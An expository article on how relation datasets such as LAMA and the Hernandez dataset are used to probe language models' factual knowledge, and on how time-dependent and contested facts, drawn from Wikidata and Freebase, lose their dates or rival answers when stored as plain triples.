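# Time-dependent and contested facts in relation datasets used to study language models

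## How relation datasets are used to study what a model knows

A relation dataset is a collection of facts in one fixed form, which researchers use to find out what a language model has learned from its training text. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. What it has learned about Berlin or Miles Davis is spread over millions or billions of numerical parameters, so researchers can't simply look it up. With a relation dataset, they can ask the model about thousands of facts in the same way and count the right answers.

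A relation dataset stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, capital, Berlin). Its builders choose a relation scheme, which is a list of relations and the rules for using them, and then gather triples for each relation. A prompt template turns the triples into questions. The template for place of birth might be "[X] was born in", where the subject's name replaces [X]. The triple's object becomes the gold label, the answer that counts as correct.

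A triple of subject, relation and object works well for place of birth. Dante was born in Florence, and no later event can change that, so a single gold label is correct for every date. Triples work poorly for time-dependent facts, where the correct object changes with the date. Until 8 September 2022, the correct completion of "The head of state of the United Kingdom is" was Elizabeth II, and since then it has been Charles III. A triple can hold only one of these answers and does not record the date. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), a multilingual study, excludes an older dataset's head-of-government relation because many of its entries had gone out of date.

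A model also has a training cutoff, the latest date that its training text covers. A model with a 2021 cutoff had no text about Charles III's accession, so "Elizabeth II" is the best answer it can give, whatever the gold label is. The model's effective cutoff, the date that its knowledge of a given subject reflects, may be earlier than its training cutoff.

### From Wikidata triple to fill-in-the-blank prompt

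*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the best-known early test of this kind, to compare language models with conventional databases of facts. Most of LAMA's facts come from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikipedia sentences with triples from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. LAMA uses 41 relations from T-REx, with at most 1,000 facts for each.

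"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" used one handwritten template per relation. For each triple, the subject went into the template and the object was left blank, as in "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". The paper kept only triples whose object is a single token, because longer answers would have required further choices about how to generate and score them. The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens, the vocabulary shared by all the tested models, by how well each filled the blank. The score, precision at k, is 1 if the gold label is among the top k candidates and 0 if it is not.

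The gold label for the composer Conti's birthplace is Florence. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, ranked Rome first and Florence second with almost the same probability, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. This counts as a failure if only the top answer is considered (k = 1), but as a success if the top two are (k = 2). The template for football clubs produced "Dani Alves plays with ___", with Barcelona as the gold label. LAMA treats the two items alike, although only a player's club can change over time.

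BERT-large ranked the gold label first for 32.3% of the T-REx facts, compared with 22.0% for a baseline that ignores the subject and always guesses the relation's most frequent object. The model scored 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one object and each object with one subject, such as "capital of", and 24.3% on relations where both subjects and objects can have several partners. When a relation had several correct objects, Petroni and colleagues removed the known correct objects other than the one being tested from the candidates before ranking.

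They regarded their scores as a lower bound because rewording a question sometimes produced a correct answer that the chosen template had missed. They also warned that a model could answer correctly without anything like understanding, since it may only have learned which names tend to appear near each other.

LAMA's data remain in use, although LAMA is old by the field's standards and BERT-large is tiny beside current models. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) begins its account of earlier recall tests with LAMA. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) chose eight relations from LAMA's T-REx part that, in their view, allow only one right answer. One of these is "is owned by", which meets that condition only if the date is fixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses about 1,000 T-REx sentences as general factual text for further training.

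Scoring has loosened with newer models. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 1,742 facts from nine relations. A model sees three worked examples and then writes up to ten tokens. Its answer no longer has to be a single token, but it must still begin with the gold label to count as correct.

### Looking inside the model

LAMA tests only a model's outputs. Petroni and colleagues called it a probe, but in most current work "probe" means a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

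The activations of most interest here sit in the residual stream. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. In their survey of work on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

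h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has added its part, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. According to *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), when a model reads the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", its early layers add facts about Davis to the vector for his name, such as that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. By about halfway through the layers, according to the paper, that vector holds what the model needs to answer.

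A linear probe tests whether some piece of information is present in such a vector. In its commonest form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where h is the activation vector, w and b are weights that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and p is the estimated probability that the label applies. Srinivas and colleagues fitted probes of this kind to tell real people, companies and products from invented ones, reading the vector at the last token of each name. They had a model make up names that resembled the real ones, so that an odd-looking name would not give the answer away.

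Srinivas and colleagues evaluated their probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two real names 0.9 and 0.4 and two invented names 0.6 and 0.1. The real name scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75; random guessing would give 0.5. The probes exceeded 0.9 for models above two billion parameters. But the same models produced specific claims about invented people just as readily, so a probe can find information that has little visible effect on what the model writes.

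Activation patching addresses that gap by copying an activation from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. For example, a model completes "Cat Stevens plays the" with "guitar" and "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". If copying the vector for "Cat Stevens" into the Miles Davis run changes "trumpet" to "guitar", that vector carries information the model uses to choose the instrument. A failed patch proves less, because later layers can still receive information about Miles Davis from the layers below the patch.

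### The Hernandez dataset and its affine maps

The dataset that Hernandez and colleagues built for their 2023 study is the counterpart of LAMA for work on activations. It has 47 relations of four kinds. The 26 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive, account for 9,696 examples, which is most of the dataset. Eight relations cover common sense (the colour of a fruit), six cover language (the past tense of a verb), and seven cover social bias (the gender a model associates with an occupation). Each example pairs a subject with a single stored object and has no date.

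Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know how a model gets from its vector for a subject to its answer. Everything in between is highly non-linear, but they proposed that for a given relation r one simple map might do the same job:

o ≈ β W_r s + b_r

In this formula, s is the residual-stream vector from an intermediate layer at the last token of the subject, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next token. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r are specific to the relation, so "capital of" and "plays the instrument" have different pairs. A map that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector is called affine.

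Hernandez and colleagues fitted the map without training in the usual sense. They took eight examples of a relation, computed for each how small changes in s change o (the Jacobian, or matrix of derivatives), and averaged the results. This average underestimates the true slope, and the factor β corrects for that. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) explains that without β, the part common to all subjects dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject.

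Two scores measure how good a map is. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map and the full model give the same next token. Causality is the share of edits that change the model's output as intended. For example, to make the model output that Miles Davis plays the guitar, one inverts the map to calculate what to add to his vector, adds it, and checks whether "guitar" becomes the most likely next token. Hernandez and colleagues obtained these scores, among others, for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. The second column is based on general knowledge of the relations, since the dataset has no such label.

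| Relation | Can the answer change? | Distinct objects | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | yes | 24 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Country's capital | yes | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person's native language | no | 30 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Country's currency | yes | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Company's headquarters | yes | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person's mother | no | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
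| Person's father | no | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company's chief executive | yes | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The bottom row doesn't show that models handle changeable facts differently, because the map does just as badly on the two rows above it, where the facts don't change (a person's father, for example). Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the cause was the large number of possible names. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, reused 25 of the factual relations and found that causality rises with how often subject and object occur together in the training text (a correlation of 0.82). Comparisons between changeable and fixed relations therefore first have to rule out differences in frequency and in the number of possible answers.

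The dataset is still in use. In 2026 Rohweder and colleagues ran 28 of its relations through OLMo-3-7B, a much newer model, and found the same spread, from 87.5% faithfulness for capitals to 7.5% for fathers. They also criticized the material. For example, only the first token of an answer is scored, and for 54 of 91 people the model's answer to which university they attended was just "University".

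### Three meanings of "the model knows it"

Suppose a model trained on text up to 2024 completes a sentence about the British head of state with "Elizabeth II". Whether the model knows about Charles III depends on what counts as knowing.

Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as being able to fill in the missing object. This test is clear and easy to apply, but the result depends on the wording of the prompt and how strictly the answer is scored. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), which looks for linear maps from subject to object in T-REx, counts a fact as known if the first token of the gold label is among the model's top three predictions. The result also depends on whether the model has to produce the answer or only recognise it. In the experiments of *The Future of Facts*, models that were trained further on other material lost the ability to produce facts they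 had learned, but kept much more of their ability to verify them.

A model can also be said to know a fact if the answer can be decoded from its activations, whatever it outputs. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-J misleading prompts. For example, they stated twice that the capital city of England is Oslo and let the model complete the sentence a third time. The model ranked the true object first on only 2% of 11,891 such prompts, although it answered correctly without the false statements. When they applied the relation's affine map to the vector at the last mention of the subject (England in this example), the true object ranked first in 54% of cases.

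GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers for that relation more than 6% of the time. The information must be somewhere in the model, so failing to decode it linearly is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Successful decoding with a trained probe can also mislead, because the probe may have learned the task from its labelled examples instead of finding the answer in the model.

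The most demanding meaning of "knows" is that changing an activation changes the answer, as when an edited vector makes GPT-J write that Google created Siri. For the British example, a researcher would have to find the activation that seems to encode Charles III, change it, and see the model's answer change. Barez and colleagues count such mechanistic evidence as the strongest of the kinds they compare, but caution that a direction that steers a model may not be the only way, or the whole way, the model represents the fact. The currency row supports this caution, since edits succeed 98% of the time with a map that reproduces only 58% of the model's own answers.

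## How a fact's dates are lost when it becomes a triple

LAMA and the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues contain no dates, although the databases behind such datasets often do. Wikidata, for example, has fields for the dates a president's term began and ended. Extracting triples discards these dates, and the extraction method also determines which president becomes the gold label.

### Facts as functions of a date

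One can add the missing date as a third input, beside the subject and the relation:

F(s, r, t) = the set of objects that are correct for subject s and relation r on date t

F gives a set because a relation can have several correct objects on the same day, or none. Each period over which this set stays the same, from one change to the next, is a validity interval, written [b, e), where b is its first day and e is the day after its last. A subject and relation form a time-dependent fact if F has different values on at least two dates, and a relation is time-dependent if some of its subjects form such facts.

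Jain, Rathi and colleagues (2020) use a similar notation in *Temporal Knowledge Base Completion*. They write a fact as (s, r, o, T), where T is a time interval, and they count time in whole units of a suitable size. For an event such as a birth, the interval begins and ends at the same time. But the date of an event differs from the period during which the statement reporting it is true. Dante was born in 1265, and "Dante was born in Florence" has been true ever since.

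Germany's recent heads of state form a holder timeline:

| Head of state | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Horst Köhler | 1 July 2004 | 31 May 2010 |
| Jens Böhrnsen (acting) | 31 May 2010 | 30 June 2010 |
| Christian Wulff | 30 June 2010 | 17 February 2012 |
| Horst Seehofer (acting) | 17 February 2012 | 18 March 2012 |
| Joachim Gauck | 18 March 2012 | 19 March 2017 |
| Frank-Walter Steinmeier | 19 March 2017 | open |

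F(Germany, head of state, t) contains only Wulff when t is 1 January 2012, and only Gauck a year later. The timeline gives one name for each day but three for 2012 as a whole.

Without the two date columns, the object can be filled in two ways. A snapshot takes the value of F on one date and discards the date. A union takes every object that was ever correct. The snapshot for 1 January 2012 is the single triple (Germany, head of state, Christian Wulff), while the union has one triple for each row of the table. A dataset can mix the two, and its users can't tell from a triple which method produced it.

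### Several answers at once, and answers that could change

A relation such as "shares a border with" can have several correct objects at the same time, whereas the correct object of "plays for" changes over time. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) points out that this difference is hard to see in training text. One sentence has the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon playing for Juventus and another has him playing for Paris Saint-Germain, just as one sentence has France bordering Germany and another has it bordering the Netherlands (on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin). Models read such sentences in shuffled order, so nothing in either pair shows whether both facts hold at the same time.

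Some relations are both multi-valued and time-dependent, which complicates scoring. Jain and colleagues imagine a system that must name a member of the French National Assembly for the years 2000 to 2003. The stored answer is Jean, but the system ranks Pierre, Paul, Alain and Claude above him. Claude served throughout the four years, Pierre joined in 2002, Paul in 2003 and Alain in 2008. If every name above Jean counts as an error, Jean ranks fifth. If the scorer removes everyone else who was ever a member, he ranks first. Jain and colleagues instead remove, for each year, only the others who were members in that year. Jean then ranks fourth, fourth, third and second, for an average of 3.25.

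Because LAMA has no dates, Petroni and colleagues had to use the method that puts Jean first. This method is fair for a country's neighbours, but it also means a model isn't penalised for preferring a player's former club, provided that club is in the data.

A fact is mutable if it could change, whether or not it has. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) compares the governor of Alaska with its capital. Nobody can say who will be governor in twenty years, but the capital will probably still be Juneau. Both facts are mutable, but only the governor has changed since Alaska became a state in 1959, so only that fact is time-dependent over that period.

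### Hard cases

Vladimir Putin was born in 1952 in Leningrad, a Soviet city that has been called Saint Petersburg since 1991 and is now in Russia. If the triple's object is the city itself, his place of birth is constant, and only the city's name and country have changed. But a language model answers with a name, so a dataset with "Saint Petersburg" as its gold label marks "Leningrad" wrong. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, found 16,191 Wikidata items that attach a country to the place of birth. They consider this generally redundant, since the place has its own entry that gives its country. But the place's country may have changed too, and one then needs the date of birth to pick the right one.

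Footballers often have a club and a national team at once. Fierro and colleagues give the example of Buffon, who played for both Paris Saint-Germain and Italy in 2018. This is correct if dates are recorded only by year, and Juventus is then a third team for 2018. Exact dates show no overlap between Italy and Paris Saint-Germain, because Buffon last played for Italy in March 2018 and joined Paris Saint-Germain in July. Treating club and country as two relations would remove most such overlaps, but LAMA has only one relation for both. For "Dani Alves plays with ___", BERT-large had "Brazil" among its top five answers, and this was counted as an error although Alves was playing for Brazil's national team at the time.

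Alves also left Barcelona in 2016 and returned in 2021, so one object can have two validity intervals. Similarly, Elizabeth Taylor and Richard Burton married in 1964, divorced, and married again in 1975. According to *Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* (2019), Wikidata represents the marriages as two "spouse" statements with different dates. Without the dates, the statements are identical and merge into one triple.

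When a German president resigns, the president of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, exercises the powers of the office without becoming federal president. A dataset could either count the acting heads of state in the German timeline or exclude them. For 1 March 2012, the correct object is Seehofer if acting holders count and nobody if they don't. But a collection of triples cannot represent "nobody", because a vacancy and a fact that no one has entered both appear as a missing triple.

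The relation "position held" causes trouble because its tense is ambiguous. One LAMA prompt reads "Pope Clement VII has the position of ___", with "pope" as the gold label. Clement died in 1534, so the sentence is false if "has" refers to the present. If the relation means "has at some time held", the label has been correct since his election in 1523 and always will be, and a person's list of positions can only grow. The reverse relation, from an office to its holder, draws on the same terms of office, but each new pope replaces the last. A dataset builder who takes both relations from the same database has to treat them differently.

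Similarly, one prompt asks for the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician who died in 2018. It uses the present-tense verb "is", and its gold label is "Labor". Strictly speaking, his membership ended with his death, but no later party can replace Labor. A sensible convention is to keep a dead subject's final value as the answer. The label then can't go out of date, even though party membership is a mutable relation. A count of mutable relations therefore overstates how many individual facts can still change.

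### How Wikidata stores a timeline

A Wikidata statement begins as a triple, and editors can add further pairs of properties and values, called qualifiers. In the notation of Falquet and Aljalbout, Wulff's term of office is

(Germany, head of state, Christian Wulff) [start time: 30 June 2010, end time: 17 February 2012]

A full holder timeline is a list of such statements with the same subject and property. Wikidata can therefore hold everything in the German table, if editors enter it. In January 2025, about 332 million of its 1.62 billion statements, or 20%, had a qualifier. Only some of these qualifiers were dates of validity. Falquet and Aljalbout found that qualifiers that limit a statement to a time, place or other context together make up less than 10% of qualifier uses.

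An undated statement can mean several things, as Falquet and Aljalbout show. The location of the 1969 Woodstock festival can't change, so dates would be pointless. The Eiffel Tower's number of floors, three, has no dates because it applies to the tower's whole existence. The Aletsch Glacier's thickness, 900 metres, is also undated, but it is a current figure that may not have been true in the past and may not stay true. Qualified statements can also be incomplete. Falquet and Aljalbout take a missing end time to typically mean that the interval has no end. Steinmeier's statement correctly lacks one, but a statement about someone who left office last week looks the same until an editor updates it.

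Some date qualifiers express uncertainty about when a single event happened, not the period during which a fact was true. Plato's date of birth, for example, has an earliest date of 428 BCE and a latest date of 427 BCE. A program that read these as start and end times would mistake the uncertainty for a change over time.

Each statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, the guidance for editors as it stood in March 2022, every statement starts with normal rank. Preferred rank is for the most current value or, where sources disagree, the one with the widest support. In a city's list of mayors, the current mayor should have preferred rank. The past positions in Hillary Clinton's entry, among them senator and secretary of state, should all have normal rank. Because preferred rank has both uses, it doesn't show on its own whether an editor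 was choosing between dates or between opinions.

Deprecated rank is for values that were never correct, such as a faulty measurement or the claim that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos. A statement naming a former mayor was once correct, so it should keep its normal rank and have start and end times. Ranks therefore help distinguish corrections from changes in the world. Correcting a wrong date of birth changes the record but not F, whereas a new mayor taking office changes F, and the record should then be updated to match.

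*Discovering Implicational Knowledge in Wikidata* reports that, after astronomers adopted a new definition of "planet" in 2006, Wikidata editors deprecated the statement that Pluto is a planet and also gave it an end time. Under Wikidata's guidance, the deprecated rank implies that Pluto never was a planet, while the end time implies that it used to be one. Which is right depends on whether the new definition applies to dates before 2006.

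Comparing two versions of Wikidata doesn't show whether a value changed because of a real-world event or because an editor corrected an error. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026), which extracts changes from Wikidata's complete edit history, lists both among the causes, along with vandalism. Editors seldom document their reasons. Only 35% of deprecations include a reason, and the two most common reasons are technical (a redirect and a withdrawn identifier).

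### Truthy statements

Most Wikidata users want a simple answer, not a list of qualified statements, so Wikidata offers them a reduced version of its contents called "truthy". According to Wikimedia's documentation, *TruthyStatementRdfBuilder*, the program that produces this version keeps only the statements with the best non-deprecated rank for each subject and property. It exports these as plain triples, without their ranks, qualifiers or references.

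Anyone querying Wikidata chooses between the versions by means of a short prefix. This query asks for Germany's head of state in the truthy version:

`SELECT * { wd:Q183 wdt:P35 ?head }`

Here Q183 is Germany and P35 is the property "head of state". The next query goes through the full statements and also retrieves the start time (P580):

`SELECT * { wd:Q183 p:P35 ?st . ?st ps:P35 ?head . ?st pq:P580 ?start }`

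The first query is shorter and returns neat triples, so it appeals to people building relation datasets. Bulk downloads also come in full and truthy versions, according to Wikimedia's *RDF binding*.

*Ontology Design Facilitating Wikibase Integration* (2022) gives the example of an employee who works for a company from 2009 to 2014. In the full export, one triple links the employee to a numbered statement and another links that statement to the job, so the dates can be attached to the statement. A third triple links the employee directly to the job. The truthy version contains only direct triples like the third, which don't show that the job ended in 2014.

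What a truthy query returns depends on the ranks. Suppose that a researcher downloads Germany's heads of state on 1 April 2017, two weeks after Steinmeier succeeded Gauck. Under the truthy rule, there are four possible outcomes:

| Ranks on the download date | Truthy answer |
|---|---|
| Steinmeier preferred, all others normal | Steinmeier |
| Gauck still preferred, Steinmeier normal | Gauck |
| Gauck and Steinmeier both preferred | Gauck and Steinmeier |
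| All normal | every president on record |

The start and end times could be complete and correct in all four cases. The first outcome is a correct snapshot, the second is an outdated snapshot, and the last is a union. Wikidata's guidance itself leads to different kinds of answer for different relations. A city whose current mayor has preferred rank yields a snapshot, but Hillary Clinton's past positions all have normal rank, so they come out together as a union. If all of Dani Alves's teams had normal rank, his former clubs would be as truthy as his current one, which would also explain a label like Barcelona, a club he had left three years before LAMA appeared.

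A reviewer of *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* observes that editors don't consciously choose which triples are truthy, because the ranks determine this automatically. Keeping the ranks up to date takes extra work. In *Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, a discussion on Wikimedia's issue tracker, one editor describes adding a new mayor of Washington, D.C., marking her as preferred and then setting the old mayor back to normal. Forgetting the last step leaves both mayors marked as preferred. Another editor complains on the tracker that most new users don't notice ranks, and that people often ask why Wikipedia displays the wrong statement. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem is.

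Cortés and colleagues provide figures for about 31 million of the more heavily edited items. Bots made 58% of rank promotions and registered users 40%. Only 4% of preferred statements have a recorded reason for their rank. Of those reasons, 62% are "most precise value", 22% "most recent value" and 6% "currently valid value". A preferred statement is thus not necessarily the current one, although the few documented cases may not be typical. Editors reverted only 0.07% of promotions within four weeks, which Cortés and colleagues take as a hint that promotions are reliable. But the revert rate doesn't capture the most likely failure, which is that nobody changes the ranks after an event such as an election, because that leaves no edit to revert.

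If a dataset's builders don't say when they downloaded Wikidata, later users can't easily find out which ranks applied at the time. Wikidata receives between 300 and 1,100 edits a minute, and its usual downloads, in JSON and RDF, contain only the latest state of each entry. The full edit history exists, but in June 2025 it consisted of 2,125 compressed files totaling 2.2 terabytes.

### Freebase and the older problem of fluents

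Freebase, a database that Google ran until 2016, instead stored dated facts by creating an intermediate node for each term of office, marriage or club membership. A politician's entry linked to such a node, and the node linked to the office, the country, the start date and the end date. Getting from the politician to the country therefore meant following two links.

Datasets derived from Freebase often joined the two links into one. In FB15k, a collection of triples that Bordes and colleagues released in 2013, some relation names still show the join. One runs from a politician through "government position held" to "jurisdiction of office", which gives an ordinary triple of politician, relation and country. Joining the links removed the intermediate node, along with its dates and the connection between its other values. If someone was first a minister in one government and later president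 of another, separate triples for titles and jurisdictions no longer show which title belonged to which jurisdiction.

Ontology engineers, who design formal vocabularies for describing things and their relations, knew this problem well before anyone tested language models. They call a relation that holds at some times and not at others a fluent, a term that John McCarthy brought into artificial intelligence in the 1960s. OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, only has relations between two things, which leaves no place for a date. In *A Reusable Ontology for Fluents in OWL* (2006), Christopher Welty and Richard Fikes proposed to relate temporal parts of things. "Germany from 2010 to 2012" and "Wulff from 2010 to 2012" become entities in their own right, and the head-of-state relation holds between them. Here is Wulff's term in this and other forms:

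| Representation | Form of the fact | Position of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal parts | Germany-2010–12, head of state, Wulff-2010–12 | on the two parts |
| Intermediate node or reified statement | Germany → term of office → Wulff | on the term of office |
| Singleton property | Germany, head-of-state-A, Wulff | on the one-off relation "head-of-state-A" |
| Wikidata qualifiers | (Germany, head of state, Wulff) [start, end] | on the statement |

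Reification turns a relation into a thing that can have its own properties. A singleton property is a relation created for a single statement and linked to the general relation. NdFluents, another proposal that Falquet and Aljalbout mention, extends temporal parts to contexts other than time. All these forms keep the dates, but they make simple queries harder to write. With temporal parts, for example, a search for facts about Germany also has to collect the facts about every part of Germany. Falquet and Aljalbout see compactness as the advantage of qualifiers over such patterns. The dates are therefore lost because database contents are converted back to plain triples, not because databases can't express them.

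### Which of LAMA's relations can change

In BigScience's *lama*, a public copy of LAMA, a row contains a subject, a property number, an object, a template, a relation type and a question. The relation type shows how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects an object can have, but not whether a fact can change. *BEAR* (2024) gives "has capital" as an example of a one-to-one relation, though a country can move its capital.

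The next table sorts 28 relations by whether F can change for a typical subject. The relations appear in Petroni and colleagues' examples or in later accounts of LAMA, including *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021). The grouping is based on general knowledge and does not come from LAMA or any of these papers.

| Change over time | Relations |
|---|---|
| Common | sports team, playing position, political party, position held, occupation, record label, owner, developer |
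| Possible but less common | citizenship, languages a person uses, capital, capital of, official language, country, location, shared border, diplomatic relations, manufacturer, named after, consists of |
| None | place of birth, place of death, place of founding, native language, original language of a film, country of origin, continent, subclass of |

Fierro and colleagues describe LAMA as containing mostly immutable relations, which fits the table only if the middle row counts as immutable. Otherwise, 20 of the 28 relations can change. Facts in some of the less obvious ones already have. Petroni and colleagues' examples include "JDK is developed by ___", with Oracle as the gold label. Sun Microsystems developed the JDK, a set of tools for programming in Java, until Oracle bought the company in 2010. Another example is "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", with the label "Hamburg". In 2016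 the airport added the name of Helmut Schmidt, a former chancellor. BERT-large's third prediction, "Schmidt", counted as wrong, although its other predictions (Hess, Hermann and Ludwig) suggest that it was just producing German names.

The first row has some independent support. Dhingra and colleagues searched a November 2020 Wikidata snapshot for subjects with different objects at different times, and chose the nine relations with the most such subjects for their dated dataset, TempLAMA. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) lists all nine. Four are in the first row: sports team, position held, political party and owner. The others are employer, head coach, chairperson, head of government and university attended. The last is less obvious, but it changes if one asks where somebody was studying in a given year.

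A person's employer and an organization's headquarters can change, and both relations appear in undated datasets used to study model internals. The dataset of Hernandez and colleagues includes headquarters. A file of prompts published by Bau Lab, a research group, has the entry "Leslie Moonves is employed by", with CBS as the answer. Moonves resigned from CBS in September 2018. The entry has no date, so its label is correct for a model whose training text ends in 2017 but outdated for one whose training text ends in 2020.

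## Facts that are disputed rather than changed

A date is enough to determine whether Köhler, Wulff or Gauck was Germany's head of state, but not to settle who was president of Venezuela in February 2019, when Russia recognised Nicolás Maduro and the United States recognised Juan Guaidó. The Venezuelan case is a contested fact, meaning a subject and relation for which informed parties assert incompatible objects for the same date.

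The notation for it needs a further input, the party p:

A(s, r, t, p) = the set of objects that party p asserts for subject s and relation r on date t

A fact is contested on date t if two informed parties give sets of answers that can't both be correct for that date. The word "informed" excludes people who would change their answer after checking an atlas. It is also the least precise part of the definition because each side in a political dispute tends to consider the other misinformed.

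### Disputes and similar cases

A question can have two answers for reasons other than a dispute:

| Situation | Example | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | Germany's head of state: Wulff or Gauck | a date |
| Ambiguous question | Bolivia's capital: Sucre (constitution) or La Paz (seat of government) | saying which sense of "capital" applies |
| Multi-valued relation | Andorra's heads of state: the French president and the Bishop of Urgell | accepting both answers |
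| Missing evidence | Homer's birthplace | evidence that nobody has |
| Misinformation | Bissau is in Congo | a reliable source |
| Contested fact | Venezuela's president in February 2019 | no source that both sides accept |

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 5,781 sets of conflicting passages into six types and explains how to tell apart three pairs of types that are easy to confuse. A conflict is temporal if every passage was true at some time, and misinformation if some passage is factually wrong. In an ambiguity conflict, each passage describes a different entity with the same name, such as Jordan the basketball player and a university teacher called Jordan, and a good answer covers both. In an inferential conflict, the contradiction appears only when the reader combines several passages, and one conclusion is right.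 A perspective conflict involves incompatible stances on the same question, while a granularity conflict involves compatible answers at different levels of detail, such as a broad diagnosis and a more specific one.

By these rules, Wulff and Gauck are a temporal conflict, and "Florence" and "Italy" as Dante's birthplace are a granularity conflict. Maduro and Guaidó come closest to a perspective conflict, but Yang and colleagues took their perspective items from political news and debates, such as whether social media companies should verify their users' identities. People in such debates disagree about what should happen rather than about what is true.

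The rules also don't cover the distinction between perspective and misinformation, which matters most for contested facts. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that Russian state media described Crimea as having "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia annexed it. Deciding whether the Russian version is a perspective or misinformation requires taking a position on the dispute. The choice affects scoring, because Yang and colleagues' misinformation items have one correct answer, while their perspective items call for a summary that presents every side.

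### A capital, a birthplace and a presidency

In 1980 Israel's parliament passed a law declaring Jerusalem the country's capital. The UN Security Council rejected the law, and most countries with embassies in Israel keep them in or near Tel Aviv. The United States recognised Jerusalem as the capital in 2017. Australia recognised West Jerusalem in 2018 and withdrew its recognition in 2022, so one government's answer can also change over time. Some governments reject Israel's claim without naming another capital, and say that negotiations must settle Jerusalem's status. A triple can't express this position, because it can name a capital but can't deny that a city is one. The Palestinians claim East Jerusalem as their capital, so the reverse query, "Jerusalem is the capital of ___", has two rival completions.

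The tango singer Carlos Gardel was born either in Toulouse, France, or in Tacuarembó, Uruguay. A register in Toulouse records the birth of Charles Romuald Gardès in December 1890. Those who favour Toulouse say that this child's mother, Berthe Gardès, later raised Gardel in Buenos Aires. But in 1920 Gardel told the Uruguayan consulate in Buenos Aires that he was born in Tacuarembó. Supporters of Toulouse think he said this to avoid trouble over French military service. Supporters of Tacuarembó doubt that he was the child in the register.

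Who holds Venezuela's presidency is both time-dependent and contested. Maduro succeeded Hugo Chávez in 2013. In January 2019 he began a second term after an election that the opposition and many foreign governments rejected. On 23 January Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, declared himself acting president, arguing that the office was vacant. The United States recognised him the same day and Britain did so on 4 February, while Russia and China continued to recognise Maduro. The opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government in January 2023.

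| Date | Russia's answer | United States' answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2013 | Chávez | Chávez |
| 1 January 2018 | Maduro | Maduro |
| 1 February 2019 | Maduro | Guaidó |
| 1 February 2023 | Maduro | nobody |

Between the first two dates, both answers change together, as they do for any time-dependent fact. On 1 February 2019 they differ, as they do on every date in Guaidó's claimed term.

### One right answer, or one for each recogniser

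On one view, every such question has a single right answer, but the evidence for it is lacking or hard to interpret. This fits the question of Gardel's birthplace, since he was born in one place regardless of what anyone recognises. If the register is convincing enough, the gold label is Toulouse. Otherwise the label is "unknown", or the item is left out of the dataset. The same view can also be applied to Venezuela, because its constitution gave the presidency to one man and an impartial court could have named him.

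Alternatively, being president or being a capital may partly be a matter of being recognised by others. The gold label then depends on who is doing the recognising, so it is Maduro for Russia and Guaidó for the United States. British courts came close to this view when appointees of both men claimed Venezuelan gold held at the Bank of England. In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó. This view makes little sense for a birthplace, because a government's recognition can't change where Gardel was born.

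International lawyers have long disagreed about how much recognition matters. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state's political existence doesn't depend on recognition by other states. For governments, the arbitrator in the Tinoco case of 1923 treated control of the country as the main test, although Britain had not recognised Tinoco's government. By that test the answer for 2019 is Maduro, who kept control of the army and the ministries. But Guaidó's supporters could agree that Maduro was in control and still deny that he was president. A dataset with separate relations for control and legal title would therefore remove part of the dispute, though not the part about legal title.

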